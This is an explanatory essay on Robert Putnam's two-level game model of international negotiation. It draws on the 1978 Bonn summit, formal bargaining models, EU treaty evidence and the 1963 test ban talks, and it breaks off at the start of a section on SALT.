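# Two-level games and arms deals that leaders could not get ratified at home

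## How the two-level game works

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and with domestic groups at the same time. A president who wants a treaty limiting missiles has to find terms that the other country will sign and that enough senators will vote for. What happens in one negotiation changes what is possible in the other. The political scientist Robert Putnam modeled this problem in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Scholars now use his model to explain why two leaders who both want an agreement may fail to reach one, or may sign one that they cannot carry out.

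Putnam started from an economic bargain, the Bonn summit of July 1978, which had turned out better than the usual theories could explain.

### The Bonn summit

The leaders of seven industrial democracies (the G7) came to Bonn blaming one another for a weak world economy. The Americans wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the others grow. The Germans and the Japanese replied that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, led the complaints about how much oil America imported. Price controls kept oil cheaper in the United States than on the world market, and President Jimmy Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress.

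In the declaration of the G7 (1978), the leaders agreed to a package of commitments. West Germany would propose stimulus measures worth up to 1 percent of its national product, the United States would raise its oil prices to the world level by the end of 1980, and Japan would try to grow about 1.5 percentage points faster than the year before.

In each of the three governments, only a minority had wanted these policies. Officials in Schmidt's office and his economics ministry favoured a stimulus, but the finance ministry, the smaller coalition party and the central bank opposed it. Schmidt privately sided with the minority, but he posed as reluctant to the end and, in Putnam's phrase, "let himself be pushed". In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its allies used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. American officials who wanted higher oil prices occasionally invited their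 foreign counterparts to put more pressure on Washington.

Putnam concluded that the minorities needed the foreign pressure to win, and that the pressure would have failed without them. He admitted that the first claim is hard to prove, since nobody can know what would have happened in 1978 without a summit. American papers from the time do support his account of how foreign pressure and domestic politics connected. That June, Vance, Blumenthal and colleagues told Carter in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance, Secretary of the Treasury Blumenthal* that a pledge on oil should give Schmidt the "quid pro quo" he felt he needed to win acceptance at home for a stimulus.

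Putnam counted virtually every Bonn pledge as kept, which is a little generous. In April 1979 Carter decided to lift the oil price controls gradually, so that American prices would reach the world level by October 1981, nine months after the promised date and well after the 1980 election. Economists have argued ever since about whether the package was wise. Bayne and Putnam recall in *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* that a more austere strategy prevailed after the second oil shock. But Putnam's question was how the deal had become politically possible, and he needed some terms to answer it.

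### Two negotiations and a vote

Level I is the bargaining between national negotiators, which ends in a tentative agreement. Level II is the separate discussion inside each country about whether to accept it. Ratification is any decision at Level II that the agreement needs to take effect, and the ratifiers are the people or bodies who make that decision.

Putnam used the term "ratification" broadly. A Senate vote is one example. If a debtor government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions then refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed even though nobody voted. The idea also applies outside democracies. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special say over whether Japan accepted the London Naval Treaty.

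The two levels are sequential in theory but overlap in practice. Leaders consult at home before they travel, and the fear of rejection at Level II can end talks at Level I before any ratifier acts. In the 1980s the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured a trade of arms for hostages, but the negotiations collapsed once they became public. The State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting* show a leader negotiating at both levels at once. In the last session, the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, refuses to let the declaration mention a growth target of 7 percent because he expects criticism in Japan, but he tells the others that they may quote him on the figure. He eventually accepts "1.5 above the previous year", from which anyone who knew the previous year's figure could work out the target.

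Ratifiers can only vote a deal up or down. The reason is simple: both countries have to accept the identical text. If country A's legislature rewrites a clause, it has in effect rejected the deal and made a new offer, which country B is free to refuse. (Putnam conceded that legislatures bend this rule when they approve a treaty with "reservations", meaning conditions of their own.)

A ratifier has to compare the deal with the no-agreement outcome, which is whatever happens if the deal fails. Often that is the status quo, and sometimes it is something worse. The deal the ratifier would have preferred is not on offer. Putnam quotes Congresswoman Lynn Martin, who explained her vote for a tax bill she disliked by saying, "The choice today is not between this bill and a perfect bill". The alternative was no tax reform.

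A country's win-set is the set of all possible agreements that its ratifiers would accept in a yes-or-no vote. A deal can be ratified in both countries only if it lies in both win-sets.

### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B are bargaining over one issue, and every possible deal is a point on a scale from 0 (best for A) to 100 (best for B). Putnam drew a similar line without numbers.

Country A's ratifiers will accept any deal up to 60, and country B's will accept any deal from 30 upwards. The win-sets overlap between 30 and 60, so any deal in that range can pass in both countries, and the negotiators haggle over where in the range to settle.

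If B's ratifiers become harder to please and their limit rises from 30 to 50, the feasible range shrinks to 50–60. This rules out every deal that A would have preferred to an even split, and A's negotiator can do nothing about it. B has gained from having difficult ratifiers, an effect the economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out decades earlier. But if B's limit rises again, to 70, no deal is possible, however skilful or friendly the negotiators are, because A's ratifiers will accept nothing above 60. Putnam thought Britain and Argentina had reached this point over the Falkland Islands before their 1982 war, after several tentative agreements had been rejected in one capital or the other.

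So far, everyone has known where the limits are. Now B's limit is 50 again, but A's leader believes his own ratifiers will go to 60 when their true limit is 52. He signs at 56. B ratifies, A's legislature votes no, and A has broken its word. This is involuntary defection, because A's leader meant to keep the promise and could not. In voluntary defection, the more familiar kind, a government could keep its promise but chooses to cheat. Both sides would have ratified a deal anywhere between 50 and 52, but A's leader missed it because he misread his own side.

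Putnam's real cases come from trade. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles that he could not keep. When a leader fails to carry out an agreement, the other government has trouble telling whether he was unable or unwilling, because a leader who has changed his mind has every reason to blame his legislature.

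At Bonn, the Germans and the Japanese worried less that Carter would cheat than that Congress would stop him. They enacted their parts of the deal more than six months before he acted on oil, with no clause to protect them if he did nothing. Carter said at the close of the summit, in the text kept by the American Presidency Project, that each leader had been cautious about promising things he could not later deliver. The wording of the commitments supports his claim. Schmidt had promised only to *propose* measures to his legislature by the end of August, and the leaders said in the G7 declaration that they would now seek parliamentary and public support.

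### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam argued that the size of a win-set depends on the ratifiers' preferences and coalitions, the institutions through which they decide, and the negotiators' tactics.

The main way preferences affect the win-set is that ratifiers accept fewer deals when they would lose less from having no agreement. For this reason, Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries like the United States to have small win-sets, and so to sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains in those they do sign. Public controversy over an issue also tends to shrink the win-set by drawing in people who have little to lose if the talks fail, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy.

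The most important institution here is the US Constitution's requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty. If all hundred senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes and 34 senators can block it. Suppose that A's hundred senators have limits spread evenly along the earlier scale: the first will accept nothing beyond 1, the second nothing beyond 2, and so on up to 100. Under simple majority rule, a deal needs 51 votes, which it gets if it is no worse for A than 50. Under the two-thirds rule, it needs 67, which it gets only if it is no worse than 34. If B's limit is 30, the two-thirds rule narrows the feasible range from 30–50 to 30–34, even though the senators' limits are the same.

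Other institutions also affect the size of the win-set. A leader with a disciplined party can count on support for a wider range of deals, so the win-set is larger. The Japanese habit of seeking broad consensus before acting makes Japan's win-set smaller. After the American Selling Price affair, Congress passed a law in 1974 that guaranteed trade agreements a yes-or-no vote, largely to reassure foreign governments that it would not reject parts of the next deal.

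Negotiators' tactics are harder to generalize about, because a large win-set makes it easier for a negotiator to conclude a deal but harder for him to refuse concessions. If he rallies the public behind a tough position, he looks immovable abroad but may turn his own voters against the compromise he will later need. If he prepares them for compromise early, the other side will see that he has room to make concessions.

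Ideally, a negotiator convinces the other side that the proposed deal is sure to pass at home and that anything slightly worse for his country is sure to fail. Putnam called this a "kinky" win-set. Carter managed something like this in 1978. He sent the Senate leader Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit and then talked at length with Schmidt about his own political troubles. Schmidt came away believing that Carter could not lift the oil price controls at once but could do so by 1981.

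Days before the Bonn summit, Vance, Blumenthal and colleagues warned Carter in *Memorandum to President Carter* that the stronger his statement on oil there, the more likely a large majority in Congress was to pass an amendment by Senator Robert Dole. The amendment would have taken away the president's power to impose fees on oil imports, which was his means of keeping a promise made at the summit.

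### Hawks and doves, or opponents on both sides

Does division at home help or hurt? It depends on what the ratifiers disagree about.

On some issues everyone at home wants the same thing, and they differ only over how much risk of failure to accept to get it. Putnam's examples include the SALT talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over long-range nuclear weapons. No senator would have objected that a treaty cut the Soviet arsenal too deeply, but hawks preferred no treaty to the kind of mediocre one that doves would have accepted. On such issues, each extra concession the negotiator wins abroad improves his odds of ratification at home, and he can point to the hawks' opposition to press for more. But strong hawks also make it more likely that he will sign an agreement they then defeat, so division at home hurts the chances of agreement.

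On other issues, opponents object for opposite reasons. In 1919 some Americans opposed the Treaty of Versailles, the peace settlement with Germany after the First World War, because it was too harsh on the defeated countries, and others because it was too lenient. Harsher terms would have gained some votes and lost others. This kind of division can make an agreement easier to reach, as Putnam showed with a small voting example.

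Take two possible treaties, X and Y, and a country that ratifies by simple majority. Its voters rank the options like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | X | no agreement | Y |
| 45 percent | Y | no agreement | X |
| 10 percent | Y | X | no agreement |

X and Y would each pass a yes-or-no vote with 55 percent, because the last group prefers either treaty to nothing. Both are therefore in the win-set, and the negotiator can sign whichever one the foreign government will accept. In a united country, by contrast, 90 percent rank X first and Y last, and the same 10 percent rank Y first and X second. X passes unanimously and Y gets 10 percent, so there is no deal if the foreign government can accept only Y.

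This result depends on ratification by simple majority, though. Under a two-thirds rule, 55 percent is not enough, so the divided country can ratify neither treaty. An American president who needs the Senate's approval should therefore expect less help from this sort of division than a prime minister who needs only a simple majority in parliament. Arms treaties also mostly set hawks against doves, although Putnam noted that an agreement trading one type of weapon for another, such as seaborne for airborne, can divide people in more complicated ways.

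### Changing the votes

A leader can loosen the limits in these examples by offering a ratifier a side payment, which is a benefit on some other matter in return for support. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements during the fight over the Panama Canal treaty.

What counts is who receives the payment. If 60 senators already support a treaty that needs 67, a favour to any of the 60 buys nothing, and a much smaller favour to one of the undecided may be worth a great deal. Foreign governments can play this game too. Each negotiator wants the other to succeed at home, so the two may quietly work together to aim concessions at the right people. (Later work on arms treaties found that a president whom senators see as dovish has to pay more, the so-called ratification premium.)

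Some benefits that win votes at home can only come from abroad, and this is how Putnam explained the Bonn summit. Suppose most legislators oppose higher oil prices, but some would switch their votes in return for more export jobs. Congress cannot legislate the faster German growth that would create those jobs, but a president can secure it at a summit in exchange for higher oil prices. That bargain wins a majority without changing any legislator's preferences, because it gives them an option they did not have before.

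Foreign pressure can also change opinion inside a country, an effect Putnam called "reverberation". Some people change their position because continuing to offend governments they depend on would hurt their interests. Others are unsure and are persuaded by a foreign source they respect. One German who came to support the stimulus late explained that even the cautious Bank for International Settlements, the central bankers' organisation in Basel, had eventually supported it.

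Foreign pressure can also backfire. A footnote in the State Department's published records shows that in February 1978, after a run of reports about quarrels with Bonn, an official on the National Security Council staff questioned whether Washington should keep pressing the Germans by tying the date of the summit to their efforts to expand their economy. Putnam thought pressure backfired less often than it helped, partly because governments stop pushing when they see that it does harm. He expected backlash to be most likely where the public regards the foreign government as an adversary, and helpful reverberation to be rarer in military talks than in economic ones. By this reasoning, pressure over an arms deal between rivals is more likely than usual to backfire and less likely to help.

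### The leader's own veto

So far the negotiator has been treated as a messenger with no opinions, an assumption Putnam dropped near the end of his article. Leaders may negotiate because they hope to gain popularity, because a foreign deal lets them do at home what they could not do alone (as with Schmidt), or because they have their own idea of the national interest. Whatever the motive, a leader who dislikes a deal can decline to sign it or submit it for ratification, even if the ratifiers would have approved it. If A's ratifiers accept anything up to 60 but A's leader will sign nothing beyond 40, the range of possible deals is 30–40.

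Woodrow Wilson is Putnam's main example of a leader who may have blocked a deal that his ratifiers would have accepted. The US Senate never ratified the Treaty of Versailles, although Wilson toured the country in 1919 to rally public support. Relying on a 1945 history by Thomas Bailey, Putnam wrote that perhaps 80 percent of the public and of the Senate favoured the treaty with certain reservations attached, and that Britain and France could have accepted those reservations. Wilson refused them, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." If Bailey's estimate is right, a treaty lay within everyone's win-set and Wilson himself stopped it. From Paris, this would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary defeat in which he had asked for more than the Senate would give.

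A leader may also refuse a deal he could get ratified, because passing it would mean relying on his opponents and losing his allies. And sometimes the public wants an agreement more than its leader does, as politically active Americans did over Vietnam in the early 1970s. The foreign government then gains leverage, because it knows the leader will lose support at home if he walks away.

### Where the model is weak

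Putnam wrote that "metaphors are not theories," and he offered the two tables as a metaphor from which others might one day develop a formal theory. Such a theory is hard to build if foreign pressure changes what ratifiers want. An analyst then cannot work out each country's win-set, the range of agreements its ratifiers would accept, before analyzing the international bargaining, because the bargaining itself changes the win-set.

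The argument can also become circular if the only evidence that a treaty lay outside one side's win-set is that it failed. Avoiding this requires separate evidence of what the ratifiers would have accepted, such as vote counts, private papers or a similar deal that passed. Putnam said that a testable version would need a proper theory of domestic politics, which he did not supply. He called for case studies instead, and some followed in *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a collection on two-level bargaining from UC Press.

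Most of his examples are democracies, where the ratifiers are easy to identify. *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process* (Boyer and Trumbore, 2000) extended the approach to other kinds of regime, but only for decisions made in international crises, which are very different from missile talks that last years.

The most practical weakness is that governments read each other's politics badly. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about domestic politics abroad. He cited a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who judged that decision-makers seldom tried such assessments and "did pretty miserably" when they did. The American papers illustrate the problem. In June 1978 Vance and colleagues were advising Carter on how to put "maximum pressure" on Schmidt, who already agreed with them. A month later, they admitted to Carter that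 they knew Schmidt's intentions only from what he had told the British prime minister and a business magazine. Their own embassy had just suggested in a cable that a larger stimulus might be easier to assemble in Bonn than a smaller one, a hint that the chancellor had allies.

These governments had trouble judging what the other could get ratified, even though they were friendly, in constant contact, and had free newspapers to read. Negotiators also have reasons to make this harder. Each one gains by understating what his own ratifiers would accept, and each can also gain by pretending to doubt that the other will deliver, in order to win a concession. So when a government hears "I could never get this accepted at home," it usually has no good way to tell whether the negotiator means it.

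## Does weakness at home help a negotiator?

Negotiators say "I could never get this accepted at home" because they expect it to win them better terms. Putnam gives an example from the Carter administration's talks with Panama over the Panama Canal. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators, and Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate. Scholars call the idea that a negotiator constrained at home gets better terms abroad the Schelling conjecture.

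The conjecture that a president can gain in negotiations from being unable to control his own legislature may seem odd, partly because people use "weakness at home" for at least three different problems. The conjecture concerns only one of them.

### Strict ratifiers, needy leaders and doubtful promises

A negotiator may have strict ratifiers, who would reject all but a narrow range of deals. He may need a deal to stay in office. Or the other side may doubt that he can get his country to ratify what he signs. A leader can have all three problems at once, but they affect the terms he gets differently.

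Strict ratifiers help a negotiator refuse concessions, as in the earlier example where country B gained when its limit rose from 30 to 50. Putnam suggested that, by this logic, a debtor country's president who is weak at home should get better terms from foreign creditors than one who is secure. His possible examples were Argentina's Raúl Alfonsín and Mexico's Miguel de la Madrid, respectively, with a question mark after each name. The same logic implies that an entrenched dictator will find it harder to plead domestic pressure.

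Needing a deal usually hurts a negotiator, as it did Nixon over Vietnam, because the other side can wait. But Putnam also found cases in which a leader's weakness at home helped him. In 1977 the Americans calculated that delay endangered Torrijos, and that without him Panama would probably be impossible to negotiate with. In 1954, when Italy and Yugoslavia were settling their dispute over Trieste, the weak Italian government warned that it could lose the next election unless it got something there. The British negotiator recalled that the Italians played this card two or three times and "it almost always took a trick".

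In both cases, the other governments feared who might come next. If they had expected Torrijos's successor to be just as easy to deal with, they would have had no reason to help him survive and could have exploited his need for a treaty.

A leader's promises are worth less when the other side doubts he can deliver. Country B's limit is 30 on the earlier scale, so a deal at 40 is 10 points better for B than its limit. If B thinks A has only an even chance of ratifying, the same deal is worth 5 points on average, assuming B loses nothing if the deal fails. A would now have to offer 50 for B to expect 10 points again. But a deal at 50 is harder to pass in A than a deal at 40, so the extra concession makes ratification even less likely.

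This kind of doubt can stop a deal. Putnam wrote that a key obstacle to Western economic cooperation in 1985–87 was German fear that the Reagan administration could not keep any promise to cut the US budget deficit, even a sincere one.

Strict ratifiers also make the other side doubt that a deal will be ratified, unless the negotiator can convince it that he has what Putnam called a "kinky" win-set, meaning that the proposed deal is certain to be ratified but one slightly better for the other side is unlikely to be.

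### Tying one's own hands

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", and used the sale of a house to show how a constraint can help a buyer. The buyer values the house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Saying that $16,000 is his limit won't convince the seller, since any buyer would say that. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

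He thought a legislature could bind a negotiator in the same way as the bet. If an American administration is free to make the best deal it can, other governments will expect it to give way rather than let the talks fail. If a law limits what it can concede, and Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change that law, the administration has a firm position that the other governments can see.

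A negotiator can also create the constraint himself. Schelling described union officials who want $2 an hour and expect management to counter with $1.60. They persuade their members that any negotiator who comes back with much less than $2 must be incompetent. Management then faces the threat of a strike that the officials could no longer prevent even if they wanted to. National leaders do something similar when they make public statements that turn opinion against any concession.

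Schelling knew this tactic can go wrong. The other side has to know about the commitment and believe in it, and often neither side is sure how strong it is. Both sides can also use the tactic. He imagined two bargainers who send each other binding final offers by post. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale, even if there was a price both would have accepted.

The seller can also get around the buyer's bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threatening to sell the house for $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. Governments do something like this when they lobby each other's ratifiers. Putnam mentions Japanese officials visiting Capitol Hill and British diplomats courting Irish-American leaders. In 1977, while negotiating an austerity programme with Italy, the International Monetary Fund's negotiator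 went directly to the unions and left-wing parties that opposed it. He then changed the proposal to emphasize long-term investment and recovery, without giving up the Fund's short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support collapsed in a dispute within the party. Strict ratifiers are less useful to a negotiator if the other side can change their minds.

### When the other side has to guess

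Unlike Schelling's buyer, who could prove that he had made the bet, a negotiator who blames his legislature usually cannot prove which terms it would reject, so the other side has to guess.

Suppose A makes B a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A's limit is still 60, so A gains 60 minus its offer if B accepts, and nothing if the talks fail. B's negotiator says his ratifiers will reject anything below 50. A thinks this is true with probability *q*, and that otherwise their minimum is 30.

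| A's offer | B's true limit is 30 | B's true limit is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Deal; A gains 10 | Deal; A gains 10 |
| 30 | Deal; A gains 30 | No deal; A gains 0 |

An offer of 50 gives A 10 points for certain. An offer of 30 gives A 30 points with probability 1 − *q*, or 30 × (1 − *q*) on average. So A concedes 50 only if

10 > 30 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* > 2/3.

If A is 80 percent sure that B's ratifiers are strict, an offer of 30 is worth 6 points on average, and A concedes. At even odds, the same offer is worth 15 points, and A takes the risk. Whenever *q*, the probability that B's ratifiers are strict, is below 2/3, A offers 30 and the talks fail with probability *q*. At even odds, half the talks fail, although both countries would have ratified a deal at 50.

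Claiming to be weak at home helps a negotiator who is bluffing more than one who is telling the truth. If B claims to need at least 50 points to ratify a deal and A believes it, a B that needs only 30 gets 20 more than it needed, while a B that does need 50 gets just enough to ratify. If A doesn't believe the claim, the bluffing B still gets a deal, but the honest B gets none.

So the honest negotiator badly wants to prove its limit. Putnam mentions the drastic option of submitting a trial agreement for ratification and letting it fail. A would also benefit from proof, because at even odds it would gain 20 points on average if it knew the true limit before making its offer, compared with 15 if it had to guess.

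Limiting A to a single offer is artificial. If A could make a second, a B with a limit of 30 would have a reason to reject 30 and hope for 50. A would know this, so it would learn less about B's true limit from a rejection, and the talks could take longer.

### What the formal models found

Since Putnam's article, political scientists have tested the conjecture in more elaborate games. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, note that many of these games put a domestic constraint on only one side and treat the other country as a single decision-maker. Those games include work from the 1990s by Keisuke Iida, Jongryn Mo, and Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff.

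Milner and Rosendorff found that a legislature more hawkish than the executive (less willing to make concessions) helps the executive only up to a point. The executive can use a modest gap between them to get closer to what it wants, but if the gap is too wide, the outcome mostly reflects the legislature's wishes. Robert Pahre found that the effect also depends on who controls what happens if there is no agreement. An executive with that control benefits from a hawkish legislature, but if the legislature has it, Pahre's predictions match Milner and Rosendorff's.

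How often weakness at home helps a negotiator seems to depend on what the modeller assumes the players know. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000) report in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* that Milner and Rosendorff's 1996 model produced this effect only under quite limited conditions. Clark and Duchesne had found it more robust in a 1995 model with different assumptions about information.

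Clark and colleagues also give a simple version of the logic. Suppose negotiators split the difference between their limits. If A will go to 60 and B's negotiator would personally accept 20, they settle at 40. If B's ratifiers insist on at least 40, the settlement moves to 50, so B gains half of the amount by which its limit rose. B gains only if its ratifiers are stricter than its negotiator, because otherwise the negotiator's own limit applies. The example also makes the big assumption that a stricter limit does not make the talks more likely to fail.

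In Mo's model, domestic groups do more than vote on the final deal. They can reject a proposed division of the gains because they expect to make their own proposal later, or to receive a better one. If a powerful group at home would demand a lot from the foreign government, that government has less to gain from waiting, so it concedes more to the negotiator now.

Iida studied involuntary defection, and his example was Danish voters' rejection of the Maastricht Treaty on European integration in June 1992. In his model, two countries divide a fixed gain, and each ratifier has a minimum share that his country must receive. Ratification depends on the minimum of the ratifier in the middle, since a share that satisfies him satisfies a majority. A negotiator who knew that minimum for certain would never submit a deal that fell short of it, so models of failed ratification need some uncertainty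 about what ratifiers want.

Leaders on both sides usually face constraints at home. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that the conjecture that such constraints help a negotiator still holds in that case if they are unequal and everyone knows what they are. A highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal from a counterpart with a low or medium constraint than if neither were constrained, and the counterpart gets a worse one.

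With incomplete information, strict ratifiers can become a liability. In the take-it-or-leave-it example, the honest B loses its deal because A doubts it, which suggests why. Tarar also found an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone) in which agreement comes late and leaves both sides worse off than if neither had been constrained. Uncertainty does not always remove the advantage of a high constraint, though.

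In these models the constraints come from the ratifiers, but leaders can also constrain themselves by making public promises. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), by Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, examines this tactic. A promise gives a leader leverage if breaking it would lose him support at home. When both leaders would lose similar amounts of support, each does better by making a promise whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made one. Suppose A's leader promises his voters a deal no higher than 35, and B's leader promises hers at least 55. Any deal they sign breaks at least one promise, and a compromise at 45 breaks both. Leventoğlu and Tarar saw this as a reason for secret negotiations. Schelling had similarly suggested in 1956 that if both parties fear a stalemate, they may try to agree on secrecy.

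### Ratifiers who hold out for more

Most of these models assume that ratifiers will accept any deal they prefer to no agreement. But a ratifier may reject such a deal because she expects a better one, as she might when the other side would have conceded much more. Putnam raised this possibility in a footnote about Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who led the opposition to the Treaty of Versailles in 1919.

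Humphreys built a model around this behaviour in *Strategic Ratification*. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and a third player, the ratifier, has to approve any deal they reach. If anyone refuses, the talks go to another round, and delay hurts everyone. Humphreys looked only at ratifiers who prefer every possible deal to no deal. Such a ratifier has no effect in most earlier models, because she would never vote no, but in this one she can matter a great deal because she can reject a deal and wait for a better one.

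His formula for dividing a dollar shows how this works. Suppose a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents today to each negotiator. The first negotiator opens by offering the second about 47 cents, and the second accepts. Suppose instead that the second negotiator needs approval from a ratifier who receives a small cut of his share and is more patient, so that a dollar in the next round is worth 99 cents to her. The first negotiator then has to offer about 91 cents, because he is in effect bargaining with the ratifier. The increase is so large because patience decides almost everything in this kind of model, and real talks are unlikely to be so sensitive to it. If the ratifier gets no cut, she has no reason to hold out, and the offer stays at about 47 cents.

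A strategic ratifier can also make both negotiators worse off. Humphreys gives an example with two issues and two impatient negotiators. Without a ratifier, the second negotiator proposes exactly what he wants and the first accepts rather than wait, so the first gets a payoff of 9 and the second gets 10. A very patient ratifier would reject this proposal and wait for the first negotiator's offer, which she prefers. To satisfy her, the second negotiator concedes mainly on the issue he cares less about, but the first negotiator cares a lot about that issue and wants the opposite of what the ratifier wants. The first negotiator's payoff falls to 8.3 and the second's to 9.7.

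Humphreys found that having a ratifier hurt both sides only when the negotiators were very impatient and the gains were hard to divide. More often, it helped one negotiator at the other's expense. A negotiator's most useful ratifier takes an extreme position on the issues he is fighting over with the other side and agrees with him about everything else. If she also wants something that neither negotiator cares for, the other side can win her vote by conceding that, and her own negotiator gains nothing.

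Voters can constrain a leader even if they never vote on the agreement. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, modelled a foreign power that makes an offer to a leader before an election and may bargain again with the winner. If nothing else were at stake, a hawkish leader would concede less than a dovish one, so the hawk gets better terms in a single negotiation.

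The election can reverse this if voters choose the leader they expect to bargain better next time. Only a hawk can credibly threaten to walk out of a bad deal, so voters need a hawk most when there is a bad deal to renegotiate or no deal yet. A hawk who signs a good deal before the election gives them less reason to re-elect her. She may therefore reject a deal that would benefit both countries or, in extreme cases, accept a worse one than a dove would. In this model, the Schelling conjecture holds only when voters judge leaders in certain ways.

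### Evidence from real negotiations

Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins concluded from their model that practically anything can happen when a negotiator needs ratification, and that either side may gain or lose. Theory alone therefore will not settle the question, and there is much less evidence than theory.

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (UC Press, 1993) contains eleven studies on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. Peter Evans, one of its editors, concluded that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose, and seldom gained from it when they did. They usually preferred to keep their freedom of action at home. This is evidence against hand-tying as a deliberate tactic, but a leader who already has a difficult legislature may still benefit from having one.

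The European Union is a good place to look for such a benefit because many governments negotiate the same treaty and then take it home to different parliaments. König and Slapin studied the talks on the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, comparing what each government wanted on more than 200 issues with what the treaty contained. They estimated what each parliament would accept by combining the country's ratification rules with the views of the parties whose votes were decisive. They inferred those views from an opinion survey of the parties' voters.

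They found that hawkish parliaments, meaning those less keen on European integration, could give their governments power in the talks. This may even have mattered more than making the first proposal. The countries that did best had a hawkish parliament and a moderately divided government, while highly divided governments did poorly. This roughly fits Milner and Rosendorff's finding that some disagreement at home helps but too much hurts. An earlier study of the same talks by Simon Hug and König found that countries with domestic constraints in more areas of the treaty gained more from it.

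The strictness of the formal rule was a poor guide to how hard ratification would be. Germany needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers of its parliament, but ratification was easy because almost every German party supported integration. Britain needed only a simple majority in one chamber, but its governments had struggled to get it.

The Amsterdam studies are seriously limited because the talks succeeded. They can show how governments divided the gains from a treaty, but the main danger of tied hands is that there will be no treaty. A fair test would also have to count failed talks. The estimates of what parliaments wanted are also indirect, since party leaders do not always agree with their voters.

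Clark and colleagues studied the farm trade talks between the United States and the European Community (which became part of the EU) from 1986 to 1993. They chose the US and the Community partly because the two were about equally powerful in trade, so any advantage probably came from something else. They argue that the EU often succeeded against the Americans because its unusual institutions gave its negotiators bargaining power. They also point out that in an earlier round of trade talks, in the 1960s, the new six-country Common Market did better than the much stronger United States. The argument is plausible, but one set of talks is not enough to separate the effect of institutions from everything else going on in European farm politics.

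Research on war offers more sceptical evidence. In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands to make threats more convincing because they want to be able to back out of a war they would regret. Reiter thinks even the anecdotal support for Schelling's ideas about tying hands is thin. However, a government that ties its hands over a threat may end up in a war, while one that does so over a treaty usually risks only the status quo. Leaders who avoid tying their hands over threats might therefore still reasonably try it in treaty negotiations.

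### Three inspections or seven

In 1962–63, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Two of the leaders were constrained at home, and one side misjudged what the other would accept. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to send teams to suspicious sites. The Soviet government saw these visits as an opportunity for spying.

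In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He thought this would be enough because he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would settle for two to four. Kennedy replied that there had been a misunderstanding and that Dean had said eight to ten. The Americans came down to seven in February 1963, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

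Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited Khrushchev that April, later said Khrushchev had complained to him about talking his ministers into accepting three inspections and then looking foolish when the Americans demanded more. Khrushchev said he would not let it happen again. Kennedy told Cousins that he and Khrushchev were in much the same position, with hard-liners pressing each of them at home. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban on all tests, and critics in Congress thought that even seven inspections were too few.

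Both leaders had a believable excuse for refusing to move, and neither got anything for it. Khrushchev had offered what he took to be the Americans' minimum, much as A does in the example when it offers 30. When it turned out to be too low, he had already used up some of his credit at home and found it harder to offer more. (It is also possible that neither leader wanted a complete ban enough to fight for one. The two governments had not settled how large an area each inspection could cover either, so the gap was wider than "three or seven" suggests.)

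The two sides ended the deadlock by leaving out underground tests, the part of the ban that needed inspections. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from outside the other's territory. In May 1963, 34 US senators sponsored a resolution supporting a ban on tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, and in early July Khrushchev proposed a treaty that left out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty later that month, after less than two weeks of talks. Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs several safeguards, including an active programme of underground testing, and in September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Both countries continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

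## Nixon, Ford and Brezhnev, 1974–1976

After the partial test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union began the SALT talks on long-range nuclear weapons. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years and left the Soviet Union with about 40 percent more launchers than the United States. The United States had more bombers, bases close to Soviet territory and a lead in MIRVs, the multiple warheads that let a single missile hit several targets.

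### Jackson's demand for equal numbers

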